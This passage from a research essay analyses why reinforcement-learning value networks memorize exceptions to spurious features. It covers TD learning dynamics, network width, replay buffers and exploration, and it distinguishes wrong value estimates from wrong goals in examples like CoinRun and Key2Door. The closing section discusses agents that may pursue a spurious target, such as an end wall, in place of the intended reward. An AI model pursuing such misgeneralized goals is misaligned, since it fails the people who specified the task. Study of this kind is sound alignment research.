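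In three Atari games, updating the network on one moment of play also improved its estimates for nearby moments, but the improvement was more than ten times smaller with Q-learning than with training on fixed targets. Gradients at nearby moments were more similar with a method that relies more on actual returns and less on the network's own estimates. This supports the view that self-generated targets encourage memorization.

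They also found that larger networks had less interference than smaller ones in value learning, but more in classification. This is the most direct evidence here that size encourages memorizing values, but it concerns states in general, not exceptions to a spurious feature.

Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. They split a value function into components, each with a number $\lambda_i$ that describes how it changes from one state to the next. A component with $\lambda_i = 1$ stays constant, and one with $\lambda_i = -1$ flips sign at every step. For a lookup table, they show that the error in component $i$ after training time $t$ is proportional to

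$$e^{-t(1-\gamma\lambda_i)}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the exponent for the flipping component is 19 times as large as for the constant one. TD learning therefore fits abrupt differences between neighbouring states long before it learns the overall level of value. By contrast, training on actual returns corrects all components at the same rate. Lyle and colleagues argue that fitting such abruptly varying targets early in training leads a neural network to treat neighbouring states separately.

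Researchers recorded how an update on each state changed the value estimates for all the others. In Atari games with frequent rewards, the network became more like a lookup table, where each update affects only one entry. In a set of games with generated levels, a critic that shared no layers with the actor was closer to a lookup table than the actor was, at least early in training. Training a fresh network to imitate the finished policy improved results on new levels in several games, which suggests that the earlier training had made the original network generalize poorly.

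Self-generated targets make a network more likely to memorize the exceptions it has visited, which supports one half of the memorization prediction. They weaken the other half, that the network will apply the spurious feature to new states. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) points out that a network with no interference between states cannot extrapolate, so it would also have no basis for assigning high value to a new wall. Real critics fall between these extremes, and the CoinRun critic generalized enough to give high values to end walls without coins. The effect of low interference on spurious value features is inferred, although the low interference itself has been measured.

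More recent work is more favourable to large value networks. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) trained Q-networks with layers 256 to 4,096 units wide on simulated robot tasks. On a humanoid crawling task, wider networks had lower TD error on both training data and held-out experience. They also trained a second network only to fit the main network's targets. When the main network was narrow, the second network had high held-out error even if it was wide. They conclude that small networks produce poor targets because fitting the values of some states disturbs the values of others.

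This is compatible with the finding that larger value networks have less interference. Keeping states separate can prevent mistakes in one state from damaging the estimates for others, but it can also stop useful corrections from spreading. Fu and colleagues drew their held-out experience from the same distribution as the training data, so rare exceptions hardly affect the result. They also measured TD error, which is zero along a route whose values are false but consistent with each other. A wider network could therefore do better on their measure and still overvalue the wall.

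### Fresh experience and replay

Repeated passes over a small dataset give a network many chances to memorize it. PPO discards each batch after a few updates, and a game with generated levels may never repeat a level. This weakens the memorization prediction, though the case for that rests mainly on argument rather than evidence. Removing repetition does not eliminate reliance on spurious correlations, since agents trained on fresh mazes still learned the wrong goal when exceptions were rare.

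Replay buffers bring back repeated training on the same data. Suppose an agent adds one experience to the buffer at each step, then makes $\sigma$ updates, each on $B$ randomly drawn experiences. On average, it trains on each experience $\sigma B$ times before discarding it. With a batch of 256, that is 256 times at one update per step and 2,048 times at eight, the highest rate Fu and colleagues tested. By comparison, the class-balanced networks that collapsed on CelebA trained on each image of a blond man about 67 times.

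The targets change between these repetitions, so the network has less of a fixed answer to memorize. Fu and colleagues note that TD learning rarely fits its training targets fully at any network size. The target stays fixed only at the last step of an episode, where it is just the reward. A wall without a coin at the end of a level would have a target of 0 each time, much like a label.

A large buffer can also preserve exceptions from before the agent settled into a routine. In the maze experiment, DQN stopped exploring after 20,000 steps. The buffer of 10,000 experiences had therefore lost all its exploratory data by step 30,000, while the buffer of 100,000 would keep some until step 120,000. This explains why the larger buffer helped, but a larger buffer may only postpone the problem.

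Replay thus increases the repetition that allows memorization, but it also keeps the minority group larger. Suau and colleagues measured the benefit of a larger buffer, while the extra risk of memorizing exceptions is so far supported only by argument.

### Correcting a false value by acting on it

An agent that is still learning can discover its own mistakes by acting on them, whereas a classifier's mistakes on new pictures do not normally become training data. If the agent values a bare wall at 0.8, goes there and the episode ends without a reward, the TD error is −0.8, and training lowers the estimate. This weakens the memorization prediction, because an agent tends to visit the states it overvalues and so collects the data that corrects them.

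The correction is less reliable when an agent undervalues a state, because the agent will tend to avoid that state and may never discover the error. The correction also fails if the reward comes from a learned model with the same error, because the agent then receives the false reward it expected.

Even an overvalued state gets corrected only if the agent visits it. In the maze, keeping 10% of DQN's actions random prevented the failure with the small buffer. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones also worked there, but it was not enough in Key2Door. The 2025 calculations suggest that the agent still reached the door without the key too rarely. With two possible actions, an otherwise optimal agent that has 20% of its actions replaced at random still takes the best one 90% of the time, and it reaches the door without the key on at most one visit in a thousand.

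A visit may also correct too little. A network with low interference could learn that one wall is worthless and still value the others, as the memorization prediction describes. Experiments in these gridworlds show that exploration helps, but it is still unknown how far a correction spreads to new states with the same spurious feature, or whether that depends on network size.

### A wrong estimate and a wrong goal

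An agent that chooses actions by comparing value estimates will stop going to the wall once the estimates are right, but one that pursues the wall for its own sake would keep going there even if it could predict that no reward would follow.

The agent that slips on the ice and walks to the wrong goal seems to be making a prediction error. Suau tested what information such agents use by changing the signal in their memory and measuring how much their action probabilities changed. After 100,000 steps, agents trained on Q-values largely ignored the signal except at the start, even though it determines which goal is rewarded. This does not show that they had come to prefer one of the goals.

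The classifier results also concern mistakes of prediction, so they are directly relevant to critics, Q-networks and learned rewards. They are less directly relevant to goals, especially in actor–critic methods, where the actor may not seek what the critic values, as in CoinRun. Correcting the critic's estimate for the wall without further training the actor would not reveal whether the agent has the wrong goal. A trained actor no longer uses its critic to choose actions, so its behaviour would stay the same whether it was pursuing the wall or repeating a habit.
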